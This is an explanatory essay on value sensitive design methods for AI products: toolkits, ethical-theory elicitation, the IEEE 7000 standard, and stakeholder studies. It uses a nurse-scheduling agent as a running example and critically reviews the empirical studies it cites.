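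Every group used the cards, so the students may have learned some of this from the rest of the course. Choosing more measures is weak evidence of better judgement. One student concluded that all the measures should have equal priority, which doesn't help anyone choose a model.

A product team would have to make its own model cards. The scheduling team could compare two versions of its agent, one that fills nearly every gap but gives most of the extra shifts to a third of the nurses, and another that spreads the shifts evenly but leaves more gaps. Seeing the figures side by side would make it hard to treat the choice as purely technical. But the cards can only compare effects that somebody has decided to measure, so they won't show the messages that wake a nurse's family if nobody has counted them.

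### The AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues built their toolkit for an earlier stage, when designers are still deciding what an AI product should do. It has three parts. A library explains eight things AI can do, such as detect, forecast and generate, with two examples of each. A deck of 24 cards covers values and harms. The third part is a blank grid called the Value–Tension Map, where a designer can put one card on each axis and place product ideas between them.

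Fourteen of the cards name values that a design should enable, and ten name values that it should safeguard, following Umbrello and van de Poel's distinction between promoting and respecting values. Each card has a definition, questions and real examples. The designer places a value next to a potential harm while thinking about a specific AI capability. The harm cards are apparently the ten safeguarding cards, since the researchers give "human oversight" as an example, so each would stand for something people could lose if the design went wrong.

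In the first study, 30 designers watched videos of an early version of the toolkit and rated it on seven-point scales. It scored 6.47 for overall usefulness but only 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. These scores are only first impressions, because the designers had not used the toolkit themselves. Twenty-six were hesitant because it was on a website separate from the software they normally worked in. Twenty-one objected to the sliders for scoring a design on each value. "What's the difference between a 5 and a 6 on Trust?" one asked. The researchers removed the sliders, moved the toolkit to FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use, and added the Value–Tension Map.

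In the second study, 12 designers each used the new version in a session of about 90 minutes, including roughly 45 minutes for a design task. The task was to invent an AI product that would support students' well-being or help city residents feel connected to their neighbours.

One designer was sketching a study tool that suggested breaks when it detected stress. After placing the autonomy card next to the creativity support card, the designer realised that the tool took a choice away from students in the name of helping them, and restructured the whole concept. Another designer had planned a personalised neighbourhood feed for each resident. While using the map, the designer began to wonder whether people who each see a different neighbourhood are really living together. The revised design kept the personal feeds and added a shared one.

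These are good examples of designers finding a value tension while they could still address it. The numerical result is less convincing. Designers who met harm cards in the first ten minutes reportedly made 3.26 substantial changes on average, compared with 1.84 for those who met them later. Nobody assigned the designers to see the cards early or late, so the more reflective ones may have turned to them sooner. The averages are also puzzling, because whole numbers of changes made by 12 or fewer people can't average 3.26 or 1.84, even after rounding. And the designer the researchers quote to illustrate the early effect spent "the first 15 minutes or so" thinking only about features.

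None of the designers did the task without the toolkit. A researcher who had led the toolkit's development ran the sessions and did the first analysis. All the participants were design professionals with time set aside for reflection. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues acknowledge that engineers or product managers might need different support, and that a team on a tight schedule could find the interruptions a burden.

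### Which format to use

The choice depends mostly on what the team can still change. In 2024, *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* reported that nobody had yet studied how a toolkit's form affects its users or their results. The table is therefore a judgement based on how each format works. The group sizes and times for the Envisioning Cards and Judgment Call are estimates, while the others come from the sessions described above.

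| Format | Best stage of work | Group | Time | What the team gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envisioning Cards | First discussions of an idea | 2 to 8 people | From 15 minutes | Questions about people and effects it hadn't considered |
| AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit | Early concepts, before engineers start building | One designer, or a small group sharing a whiteboard | About 90 minutes | A revised concept and a map of a value tension |
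| Moral Imagination workshop | Early development or a major change of plan | 8 to 16 people | One or two days, plus intake and follow-up | Responsibility objectives |
| Judgment Call | A specific product or feature to review | 4 to 10 people | One to two hours | Imagined reviews and a list of concerns |
| Value Cards | Several working models to choose from | Groups of four | One class meeting, plus time to make the cards | A reasoned choice, or a record of why the group disagreed |

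The scheduling team has eight members, just enough for the full workshop. The workshop would be most worthwhile before a big decision, such as whether to let the agent learn from nurses' past replies. For a smaller change, such as redesigning the message that asks a nurse to come in, an afternoon of Judgment Call would be enough to produce questions for interviews with nurses.

UXP2's steps for the game Judgment Call end with a discussion. At Google, exercises that ended this way typically had little lasting effect, so teams should reserve the last twenty minutes to write one or two responsibility objectives, each with a person responsible and a deadline.

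## Do ethical theories bring out values that teams otherwise miss?

A team can learn what people care about from interviews and value exercises, but people also care about things that shouldn't guide a design. If most nurses on the ward want the scheduling agent to give the least popular night shifts to agency staff, the team still has to decide whether that is fair to the agency staff, and more interviews with the same nurses won't settle it.

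Some philosophers conclude that value sensitive design needs an ethical theory to judge the values it collects. Researchers in Vienna also claim that ethical theories help people notice values they would otherwise overlook. This claim is easier to test than the first, and the researchers have tested it on students.

### What people value and what they ought to value

In a 2011 article that also forms a chapter of the thesis *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology*, the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that facts about what stakeholders value don't show what anyone ought to do. A team that treats its interview results as instructions therefore moves from what people value to what it should do without justifying that step. Manders-Huits calls this the naturalistic fallacy.

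*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by VSD founders Friedman, Kahn and Borning, states that "is" does not imply "ought". Manders-Huits replies that the same passage makes values "depend substantively on the interests and desires of human beings", which again describes what people happen to want.

One of Manders-Huits's examples is an online system that advises patients with aneurysms. The patients can't see how it reaches its advice and don't know the alternatives. Even if many of them say they fear for their autonomy, the designers can't be sure what to change, because the patients may misunderstand the system, mean different things by "autonomy", or change their minds after using it. Manders-Huits therefore wants stakeholders to discuss their values critically instead of just answering a survey.

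In *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) argue that value sensitive design gives designers no way to justify a choice between conflicting values, and that designers often leave their own moral views unstated. They also argue that finding a value everybody holds wouldn't help, because everybody could be wrong.

VSD's proponents mainly reply that it shouldn't be tied to one ethical theory, because moral discourse is "rife with disagreement", a phrase Cociancig and Heuer quote from a book by Batya Friedman and David Hendry. Designers may use whichever theory they like. VSD's founders once held that some values are universal, but later declined to give a definite answer.

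This reply is reasonable for a method that people with different moral views have to share, but it also leaves teams free to use no theory at all. VSD researchers accept that part of the problem is unsolved. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) includes framing and prioritising values among its challenges.

The objection is strong against a team that turns survey results directly into requirements, but it isn't an argument against asking people. Jacobs and Huldtgren agree that designers should listen to stakeholders. The critics worry that VSD lets in too many values, including people's whims, and their objection doesn't show that it misses any.

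The critics also disagree on a remedy. Jacobs and Huldtgren recommend "mid-level" principles, such as respect for autonomy, because grand ethical theories are often too abstract to guide action and people who disagree about those theories can often agree on such principles. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes a version of value sensitive design for healthcare robots that draws on the ethics of care and includes attentiveness and responsiveness among its basic elements. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* uses the capability approach, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be.

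### Three theories as questions

Value-based engineering is a design process that uses ethical theories to elicit values and turns those values into requirements. It uses three of the grand theories together. Utilitarianism judges an action by its consequences for everyone's well-being. Virtue ethics concerns what makes a person's character good. Deontology holds that people have duties that good consequences can't cancel.

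The table gives the question that each theory suggests, in simplified form, with an invented answer for the scheduling agent.

| Theory | Question for the team | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | If many people used this, what good and bad consequences could it have for users and others? | Wards have fewer gaps, but agency nurses lose income |
| Virtue ethics | How could widespread use change people's character? | Nurses learn which reasons the agent accepts and begin to exaggerate |
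| Deontology | Which principles that you would want everyone to follow does it support or violate? | Nobody should have to reveal a child's illness to get a day off |

VSD's stakeholder analysis had already identified the agency nurses' income and the child's privacy, but it had missed the effect on nurses' honesty. That effect is easy to miss because exaggerating doesn't obviously harm the nurse who does it, though it is unfair to colleagues who tell the truth.

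### The comparison with product roadmaps

In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) compared these questions with product roadmapping, in which a company plans a product's features based on expected technology, competitors and customer needs. Spiekermann has a stake in the result because she developed value-based engineering and helped develop the standard based on it.

The participants were 71 master's students in information systems, who worked on three products:

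- 12 students worked on an app that manages bicycle couriers who deliver restaurant food;
- 24 worked on a "smart" teddy bear for children aged two to nine;
- 35 worked in 18 teams on a telemedicine system that connects patients with a general practitioner online and then refers them to recommended specialists.

The teddy bear and the courier app were fictitious, although the app resembled the delivery service Foodora. The telemedicine system belonged to a real start-up, whose chief executive presented it to the class.

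After about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, the students made a roadmap for their product. Several weeks later, after six hours on the three theories, they examined the product again. They listed benefits and harms for stakeholders, then effects on people's virtues and vices, and finally personal maxims that the product might support or undermine. They named the value behind each point and suggested product features to address it.

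The students produced 2,119 ideas. Coders gave similar ideas a common label and picked out those that expressed or implied a value. They sorted the values as individual, social, technical, economic, environmental, or a combination of these. Two coders independently coded the ideas for the teddy bear and the courier app, and settled their differences by discussion. Their agreement scores were 0.69 for the teddy bear and 0.65 for the courier app, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If a student repeated an idea, it counted only where it first appeared.

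The originality score is higher when fewer participants had the same ideas. If a student had two ideas, one shared by 80% of the group and one by 40%, the average would be 60% and the score 0.4. The table shows averages per student, or per team for the telemedicine system.

| Measure | Roadmap | Three ethical analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Stakeholder groups | 2.3 | 4.9 |
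| Value ideas | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Classes of value | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Originality (0 to 1) | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The kinds of value differed too. Technical values such as IT security and ease of use made up 62% of the value ideas in the roadmaps but only 5% in the ethical analyses. Individual values rose from 19% to 51% and social values from 2% to 11%. Economic values hardly changed, at 15% and 14%, so the students still considered business when they thought about ethics.

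These differences are large, but the study's design favoured the ethical analyses. The students were told to identify harms in those analyses, and to cover technology, competitors and user needs in the roadmaps. It is still striking that nobody mentioned any harm in a roadmap for a toy that might record children. The students also did three rounds of ethical analysis but only one of roadmapping, and they always did the roadmap first. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that the fixed order is a problem and advise caution about their statistical tests.

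The rule about repeated ideas solves only part of this problem. It prevents the ethical analyses from getting credit for ideas already in the roadmap, but it also removes common ideas, such as IT security, from the later rounds, which makes the remaining ideas look more original. This may partly explain why deontology, which was applied last, scored 0.69 for originality and utilitarianism only 0.54. An idea can also be rare because it isn't very important.

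The comparison with roadmapping overstates what the theories would add for a team that already uses VSD. VSD also asks about benefits and harms to direct and indirect stakeholders, which is nearly the same as the utilitarian question. That question produced 9.3 of the 17.8 new value ideas per person, while virtue ethics added 5.9 and deontology 2.5. The best available estimate of what the theories would add to VSD is therefore the roughly eight ideas per person from virtue ethics and deontology. Even that may be too high, since a VSD team given two extra rounds would probably think of more ideas too.

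### What each theory added, and what all three missed

*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), also by Bednar and Spiekermann, compares the three theories with one another. It uses the same students and 1,264 value ideas from the ethical analyses, so it isn't independent evidence that the approach works. Its totals include ideas that students repeated across analyses.

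Utilitarianism produced the most ideas, 583, and covered economic and technical values best. Many of these ideas were familiar concerns. For all three products, at least a third of participants mentioned health, privacy, and productivity or profit. Others were more specific to the product, such as the teddy bear's effect on the relationship between child and parent.

Students produced 386 ideas using virtue ethics, two-thirds of them about virtues. They thought an app with strict delivery times might make couriers more punctual, and a child who always had a digital companion might become less courageous without it. Of the 47 virtues students named in the three analyses, 44 came up under virtue ethics. This result is partly circular, because only the virtue question asked about virtues. Still, a team that never asks about character will probably not discuss it, so the virtue question is the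 most useful addition to VSD's usual questions.

Students produced 295 ideas using deontology. It had the largest share of intrinsic values, meaning those that are good in themselves (57%, compared with 47% for utilitarianism). Students named freedom, equality and dignity, and feared that the products would reduce human contact. But more than half of the students brought up privacy again, which suggests that some were repeating a familiar principle without much reflection. A team with little time could use the deontological question mainly to check which of its earlier points involve a principle it won't compromise.

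None of the three theories brought out many environmental values, which made up about 1% of the value ideas. The article says that an environmental value came up only for the courier app, where bicycles would replace cars, but its appendix shows that a quarter of the students working on the teddy bear mentioned environmental protection. Even so, the ideas included very little about electronic waste or the energy that AI features use. Any team could easily add a direct question about energy and waste.

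Students also had few ideas about social values, and almost five times as many about individual ones. Virtue ethics didn't change this, although many of its defenders emphasise community. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* suggests trying the exercise with people from more collectivist cultures, or with other traditions such as Confucianism and Buddhism.

As in the game Judgment Call, the students had to imagine other people's views, and no couriers, children or patients checked their answers. Using the theories also doesn't fully resolve the philosophers' objection. Students answer the deontological question with personal maxims, which show what they believe about duty, and a team still has to argue about which of those beliefs are right.

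### Finding harms and investing anyway

In *Bridging ethics and technology design*, a dissertation that Spiekermann supervised, Bednar (2023) examined whether the ethical analyses changed the students' opinions of the products. After the roadmap and after each analysis, the students said whether they would invest. The telemedicine teams also judged a version that included their own improvements.

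All 18 telemedicine teams found possible harms in at least one analysis, and 16 found harms in all three. But 13 would have invested after the roadmap, and 15 were willing to invest at the end. Six teams chose to invest every time. One team's virtue analysis listed eight benefits and 11 harms, including damage to patients' trust in doctors, but the team cited only the benefits to justify investing. Other teams disregarded their analyses and wrote about the platform's power to transform healthcare.

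Bednar describes this as a bias in favour of new technology and suspects that the chief executive's presentation encouraged it. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why two teams refused at every stage to invest, even though they had found more benefits than harms overall. One of them doubted throughout that patients would prefer the platform to a doctor they trusted. Many teams, optimistic or not, seem to have made up their minds early and then given their ethical findings little weight.

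Investing in a product can also be reasonable if the company can fix its harms. Of the 17 decisions not to invest, eight changed to yes when teams took their improvements into account. Bednar considers it telling that only eight of all 54 decisions changed this way, but only those 17 could have, so the comparison with 54 understates the effect of the improvements.

The ethical analyses had more influence on how students judged the other two products, the courier app and the teddy bear. Students who examined either one became more critical, and the deontological analysis led to the most refusals. In a follow-up with 31 people, each of whom applied just one theory to the courier app, 21 would have invested after the roadmap and only 10 after the ethical analysis. With their own changes to the design, 28 would have invested, based on the results for the three groups (the text gives 27). Deontology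 again appeared to lead to the harshest judgments, but the percentages imply that its group had only eight members.

Both an ethical analysis and a proposed fix can therefore change people's opinions of a product. Opinions changed least in the case most like working life, which involved a real company and had an enthusiastic founder in the room. The students in that case also differed from the others in working in teams on a medical product, so the founder may not be the reason. A product team could reduce the risk by writing a responsibility objective for each serious harm before deciding whether to go ahead.

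### The standard based on this approach

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, approved the IEEE 7000 standard in June 2021. In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) present it as the standardised form of value-based engineering. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC later adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, and IEEE SA's *IEEE/ISO/IEC International Standard* (2022) lists it as active.

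According to the summary by ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), the standard is for organisations of all sizes and covers the early stages of a project, when a team explores and develops a concept. Its main steps are below, with the scheduling agent as an example.

1. The team writes a concept of operations, a description of how the system will work and in what setting. For the agent, this would include same-day messages and the monthly cost reports.
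2. The team elicits ethical values together with selected stakeholders and ranks them. The nurses might put rest on their days off above quick replies.
3. The team turns the values into ethical requirements, such as a limit on how often the agent may message a nurse who is off duty.
4. The team assesses the risks to these values and designs the system to reduce them, for example by checking whether the limit would leave shifts dangerously short of staff.

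Throughout the process, the team keeps a record that links each value to the parts of the design that serve it.

Bednar reports that the Vienna findings informed both value-based engineering and the standard. For example, students found virtues difficult to work with, so value-based engineering asks only which vices a system might encourage or which virtues it might damage. Bednar also presents the findings as an empirical justification for value-based engineering, but they can't be an independent test of a method they helped to create.

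Value-based engineering also arranges values in layers. The top layer contains core values, such as trust. The second contains the qualities that support or weaken a core value in a particular setting, and the third contains the features of the technology that affect those qualities. For the scheduling agent, privacy could be a core value, the confidentiality of nurses' reasons could be a quality, and the rule about who can read the log could be a feature.

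This partly answers the critics of VSD, because a written ranking makes the designers' moral choices visible and lets other people challenge them. But the ranking still depends on who takes part and how they argue. Jacobs and Huldtgren's complaint about abstract principles also applies. The team can list both a nurse's duty-based objection to a message at six in the morning and a utilitarian case for safe staffing, but neither theory provides a way to combine them.

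There is little documented use of the standard on AI. IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* describes how msg Plaut, an Austrian IT consultancy, applied it to an education-technology project. This shows that a company can use the standard, but it isn't clear evidence about AI systems. The telemedicine platform is more relevant to AI because it recommends doctors to patients. A 2019 analysis of the platform produced a list of 13 core values, including health, trust and equality, but this was two years before the IEEE approved the standard.

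The standard also gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness, according to the overview by ISO/IEC/IEEE. The scheduling team could follow every step and agree that the agent must share out night shifts fairly, but its engineers would still have to work out how to measure fairness.

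## How do teams learn what affected people value, and whose values count?

The students who applied ethical theories to a courier app did not consult any couriers. A team that guesses what other people value can be wrong without finding out. Wikipedia's editors, for example, use automated tools that efficiently detect and undo poor edits. *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) cites research showing that these tools also drove away large numbers of well-meaning beginners by reverting their work. The tools protected the quality of articles but violated the community's own rule, "don't bite newcomers".

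Jakesch and colleagues found in a survey that practitioners' values can differ from other people's. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot, 2023) cites that survey in arguing that teams should learn values from stakeholders instead of starting with a ready-made set.

But people's answers don't show their values directly either. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* questions the common assumption that values are preferences in people's heads that an interviewer can collect by asking. It examines what designers are doing when they answer such questions, as well as what they say. A nurse who tells an interviewer that she values patient safety may be describing what matters to her, or she may be defending her decision to turn down an extra shift. Teams therefore have good reason to ask in more than one way, and the table compares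 four.

| Method | What people do | What the nurse-scheduling team might learn | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary and workshop | Note moments when the system bothered them, then discuss why | A nurse declined a shift and worried all evening about how it would look | Effects that users can't see, and people who don't use the system |
| Survey of listed values | Rate values or choose from a list | Nurses on 40 wards care more about privacy than about quick replies | Values that aren't on the list, and what people mean by those that are |
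| Co-design | Help to shape the system and try working versions | Head nurses want to send the messages themselves | Groups that take no part in the design |
| Analysis of opinions | Write or explain what they think, so that somebody can look for the values behind it | Many complaints about nights are really about short notice | People who write little, and anything they take for granted |

### Starting from things that went wrong

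In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) studied 12 academics from different disciplines who use language models as research assistants. For two weeks, participants kept a "misalignment diary" of moments when a model's response didn't fit what made sense, felt right or seemed important. They recorded what they had asked for and why, where the response went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended.

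They then took part in one of four workshops, each about three hours long. Each participant presented two diary entries, and the facilitators led them from what had happened to why it mattered, and then to the value at stake. The facilitators explained what they meant by a value and gave examples, but offered no list, to avoid influencing the answers. Each group chose one problem and spent the rest of the workshop inventing ways for users to deal with it. Their ideas included a map showing which part of the world an answer reflects and a daily limit on use.

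The diaries contained concerns that a development team would have found hard to guess. One participant asked for advice on dealing with distress among research subjects, and the model suggested that the study was not true to its approach if it left out people in the middle of a mental health crisis. Another asked about anti-slavery movements and received mostly American material. The values that participants saw at risk included scientific integrity, reliability, intellectual humility, human care and sustainability.

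Many other entries were about invented references or code that didn't work, and participants often struggled to get from an incident to a value. The published list of values even includes a complaint, "lack of critical self-reflection". Arzberger and Liscio's team also recruited participants through their own academic networks, so the results reflect people with unusually firm ideas about good research. Even so, other teams can use the researchers' observation that people rarely mentioned values outright and mostly revealed them when something went wrong. Asking a nurse about the last message that annoyed her gives her something definite to react to, as the concrete questions in a value-oriented interview do.

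### Asking people to rate a list

A survey can reach many more people, but the researchers have to decide in advance what to ask about. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, surveyed 109 people about system prompts, which are developers' instructions to a chatbot that take precedence over anything the user types. The researchers first sorted 1,309 real system prompts into seven topics, such as the chatbot's role, communication style and safety rules. Participants read examples and used a five-point scale to rate the importance of 13 values from value sensitive design, the 12 on Friedman and Kahn's list plus courtesy.

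Privacy came first, with almost 80% of participants rating it extremely important, followed by freedom from bias and human welfare. Environmental sustainability and identity came last, but even the lowest average rating was 3.32 out of 5. People can rate everything as important when they don't have to sacrifice anything, so we can infer little from these ratings about what they would give up.

Participants also chose up to five values for each of three randomly assigned topics, and this changed the order. Freedom from bias came first on average and privacy third. Many people chose calmness and courtesy for prompts about communication style. About 40% chose identity for prompts that give the chatbot a role, although identity had been near the bottom of the overall ratings. A team that used the overall ratings to shorten its list would have dropped identity even for the prompts where many people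 chose it.

The answers about control were more specific. While 79% of participants wanted some influence over system prompts, only 8% wanted to edit them without restrictions. Some said they didn't trust themselves to do it well. These details are much more useful to a designer than a high score for autonomy would be. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that all their participants spoke English and that the study measured stated preferences rather than behavior.

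For the scheduling agent, a survey would be most useful after the team had talked to some nurses. The team could then use it to find out how many nurses share a particular concern, such as the worry that colleagues might read their reasons for requesting a day off.

### Designing with Wikipedia's editors

In co-design, stakeholders help to design the system as well as describing what they want from it. Value-sensitive algorithm design brings some of this into the choice of an algorithm. Zhu and colleagues divide it into five steps:

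1. find out what the stakeholders value and where their interests conflict;
2. choose possible algorithms and build prototypes;
3. work out with the community how to test them;
4. release them, collect feedback and make changes;
5. evaluate whether people accept the system, whether it is accurate and how it affects the community.

The researchers tried the method on software that recommends new members to WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who improve Wikipedia's articles on a subject such as medicine or military history. They posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 active projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. The software could have sent invitations automatically, but the organisers wanted to keep that job. One wrote that the point was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm". So the software recommended people, and the organisers decided whom to invite.

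The replies also revealed a conflict. Organisers preferred editors with some experience, while Wikipedia as a whole badly needed to keep its beginners. Experienced editors might have crowded out beginners in a single ranking, so the researchers ranked the two groups separately.

The researchers sent out recommendations in four batches over six months and changed the software after the first two. At first, the recommendations came with explanations based on research into why new members stay. Organisers didn't find these helpful, so the researchers rewrote them to show what each person could contribute. They also added a filter after organisers noticed vandals among the recommended editors.

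The sixteen organisers who actively used the software received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations, inviting beginners about as often as experienced editors. Their comments were positive, but the highest-rated of the four algorithms, which counted a person's recent edits to the project's articles, averaged only 3.24 out of 5, and the other three averaged less than 3. Experienced newcomers whom organisers invited became significantly more active in the projects than a baseline group. Ranking the groups separately gave beginners an equal chance of an invitation, but Zhu and colleagues list no similar gain for them among their main findings.

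*Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020) used the same approach to study ORES, a machine learning system that predicts the quality of Wikipedia edits. Different groups of stakeholders agreed on five values. They wanted ORES to reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia, leave the final decision to people, suit different ways of working, encourage positive contact with diverse editors, and help people and algorithms earn the community's trust. These values are closer to design decisions than "autonomy" or "trust" alone, and their conflicts are easier to see. For example, leaving every final decision to a person limits how much work the software can save.

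Engineers also have to be able to use the results of such a process. Sadek and colleagues point out that technical staff often don't know how to use the results of a co-design workshop and come to see the workshop as extra work. In their framework for chatbots, the team and its stakeholders use canvases and blank cards to make three design documents together. Each is meant to record stakeholders' values and guide the engineers who build the chatbot. They propose to test the framework by interviewing workshop participants and surveying the chatbot's intended users.

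### Getting from an opinion to a value

Organisations often already have many complaints, survey comments and other texts in which people express opinions. Axies, a method that Enrico Liscio and colleagues published in 2021, helps people find the values in these texts. Annotators read opinions one at a time and name the value behind each. Software chooses which opinion to show next, so that annotators see a wide range and avoid repetition. Each annotator builds a list of values, and the group then combines the lists.

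In the test of Axies, six annotators listed values for two subjects, COVID-19 measures and sustainable energy. Two policy experts and 72 crowdworkers then evaluated the lists. The values were specific to each subject, reasonably consistent between annotators and easy for others to understand. The test didn't show whether the people whose opinions the annotators had read would agree with them about what they valued. A scheduling team could check this by showing nurses the values it had found in their comments.

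Moral graph elicitation leaves more of the interpretation to the participants. Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) developed it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* to decide which values should guide a language model. A participant first says how a chatbot should respond to a difficult question, such as one from a girl considering an abortion. An AI interviewer then asks what the participant would pay attention to in such a situation, and why. The result is a "values card", a short description of what someone pays attention to when acting on a particular value.

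Suppose a nurse offers an opinion about a feature, such as "The agent should never message me on my day off." If asked what she pays attention to on a good day off, she might say she wants to stop listening for her phone. Her card would then be about being able to forget work completely. A colleague who wants *more* messages because she needs the overtime might end up with a similar card, if she dislikes not knowing when the messages will come. Fixed on-call days could suit both of them, despite their opposite opinions about messages.

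Participants next compare pairs of cards. They read a short story about somebody who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and say whether the person has become wiser. These judgements form a network called the moral graph, where each link between two cards means that people consider the second wiser than the first in a particular context. A team can follow the links to find the values that many participants consider wise in a given situation, without counting how many people began with each opinion.

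In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, 89% of participants felt the process represented them well. The same share considered the final graph fair, even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although the researchers hadn't designated anyone as an expert.

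This is impressive for such divisive questions, but people can feel well represented without getting a better chatbot. The method also depends heavily on its interviewer and stories. A leading question could change what goes on a card, and a well-written story can make almost any change of mind look like growth.

### Should a team start with a list?

Some values are so particular to an activity that a general list is unlikely to include them. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) asked eight young Korean Christians to keep a diary of their prayers for two weeks and interviewed them before and after. From these, the researchers identified four values: self-reflection, serenity, community and authenticity. Serenity is close to calmness, which is on Friedman and Kahn's list, but the other three have no obvious equivalent there.

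Authenticity meant being sincere and feeling a genuine connection with God. One man had tried getting ChatGPT to write his prayers, but was dissatisfied because it left him nothing to work through. He preferred a Bible app that asked him questions. People also valued community. Praying together encouraged some of them, but others couldn't pray honestly in front of an audience. A designer who knew only that they valued community might have added a sharing feature that made it harder for some of them to pray honestly.

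The researchers then showed four ideas for AI systems to 21 people, five of whom had kept diaries. The most popular was Daily Thankful, which would search a person's messages, photos and posts for things to be thankful for. Fourteen people were willing to use it, but some objected that the purpose of a prayer of thanks is to find those things oneself. A team that only counted how many people were willing to use the system would have missed this objection.

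Researchers disagree about whether lists of values help or hinder teams in discovering what people value. In 2009, Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues objected that value sensitive design (VSD) relied too much on classifying values in advance, and wanted researchers to start with how people express values in their own surroundings. In 2012, Alan Borning, one of VSD's founders, and Michael Muller argued that VSD should claim less about universal values and make clear where its lists come from and what they are for. They also wanted publications to include more of what participants say and to make the researchers' own voices easier to recognise. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a nurse used the word "autonomy" herself or the researcher used it to describe her views.

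These are good reasons not to treat a list as complete, but people who start without one miss things too. Privacy doesn't appear among the values that Arzberger and colleagues report from their workshops, yet it came first in the survey by Neumann and colleagues. The groups and questions were different, so the contrast proves little by itself. A likely explanation is that a diary captures moments when something visibly goes wrong, and nothing visible happens when a company stores a conversation. A list can remind people of effects they have had no occasion to notice.

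People can also make a list together. In *CALMA*, a 2025 study, groups of participants at MIT and in India discussed which qualities to judge a language model by, with little guidance from the researchers. They distinguished values (which qualities matter) from preferences (how much of each quality they wanted). They also debated whether accuracy and citations were one criterion or two, a decision researchers would have made for them by supplying a finished list.

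The most sensible order is to ask about incidents first and show a list of values afterwards. The scheduling team could let nurses talk about their week, write down their concerns in the nurses' own words, and only then ask whether anything on Friedman and Kahn's list had been a problem. If a nurse then mentions privacy, the team should ask for an example, because people easily agree that a listed value is important.

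### Who is missing, and what taking part costs

Diaries and surveys of users can't reach people who don't use the system. Agency nurses, patients and nurses' children don't have the scheduling app, although the agent affects all of them. The team would have to look for these groups separately, for example through the staffing agency and a patients' organisation.

Designers may recognise a group as a stakeholder without consulting it directly. Zhu and colleagues named three stakeholders: newcomers, project organisers and Wikipedia as a whole. They surveyed only the organisers before building the software and relied on earlier research for the other two. *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018) fairly describes the researchers as working with the Wikipedia community and not just for it, but newcomers had a much smaller part in the work than organisers did.

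Open recruitment doesn't guarantee varied participants. Kwon and colleagues invited people of any religion to keep a prayer diary and advertised in Korean and English, but all eight participants were Christians in their twenties, and seven were women. The researchers suspect this was partly because they required people to pray at least five times a week, which suits some religions better than others. A team working on a nurse-scheduling app could similarly exclude the nurses who dislike it most if it recruited only daily users.

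If 32 ward nurses and three agency nurses answer the same survey, the average will mostly reflect the ward nurses' views. The team should report each group's answers separately and give more weight to people with more at stake. A language model is a poor substitute for missing groups, even if asking it would be quicker, because it doesn't bear consequences such as losing shifts.

Whether people's answers count also depends on whether they can refuse. Wikipedia's editors have power over researchers because, under their policy, people can lose the right to edit for disruptive research. In 2014 the editors fought the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, over a new image viewer that hid information about authors and licences, and the dispute badly damaged trust between editors and developers. Zhu's team therefore had good reason to publish its plans early and let organisers choose whether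 to join. Nurses can't ban their hospital's software, so before asking for their time, the scheduling company should get the hospital to agree which decisions their answers can change.

Participants also give up time and some privacy. Each prayer diarist wrote at least ten entries and sat through two interviews of about an hour, for about 37 dollars in total. Because prayer is very personal, the researchers repeatedly told them they could leave out private details. Nurses who keep a diary about their days off would need the same freedom, and the hospital should pay them for the time, because the diary would take up some of the free time the project is meant to protect.

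The burden can continue after the research ends. Participants in *Co-Constructing Alignment* imagined users adjusting and questioning a model as they worked, but several didn't want to do this every time something went wrong. Arzberger and colleagues warn that such features could shift work onto users and insist that developers remain responsible for harmful defaults. If nurses keep having to tell the agent to leave them alone at night, the developers should change the default instead of adding another setting.

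### When people want something the team thinks is wrong

Some apparent conflicts over values are disagreements about facts. One organiser of the military history project thought that talking to its members was not enough to show interest in the subject. But an analysis of 15 years of Wikipedia data had found that newcomers with personal ties to a project did well in it. Zhu and colleagues therefore included algorithms based on such relationships as well as ones based on shared interests. Organisers could try the recommendations and still decide whom to invite. This is a good way to handle a factual disagreement when mistakes do little harm, though organisers' ratings of the recommendations can't show which newcomers will stay longest.

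Other demands are morally objectionable whatever the facts are. Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design* explains that, under VSD, values such as justice and human dignity have moral standing whether or not a particular group accepts them. A group's belief in slavery, for instance, doesn't make slavery acceptable. How a value works in practice may still vary considerably between cultures. Borning and Muller's doubts about universal values are a reason to use this argument sparingly, since a team can easily mistake its own customs for justice.

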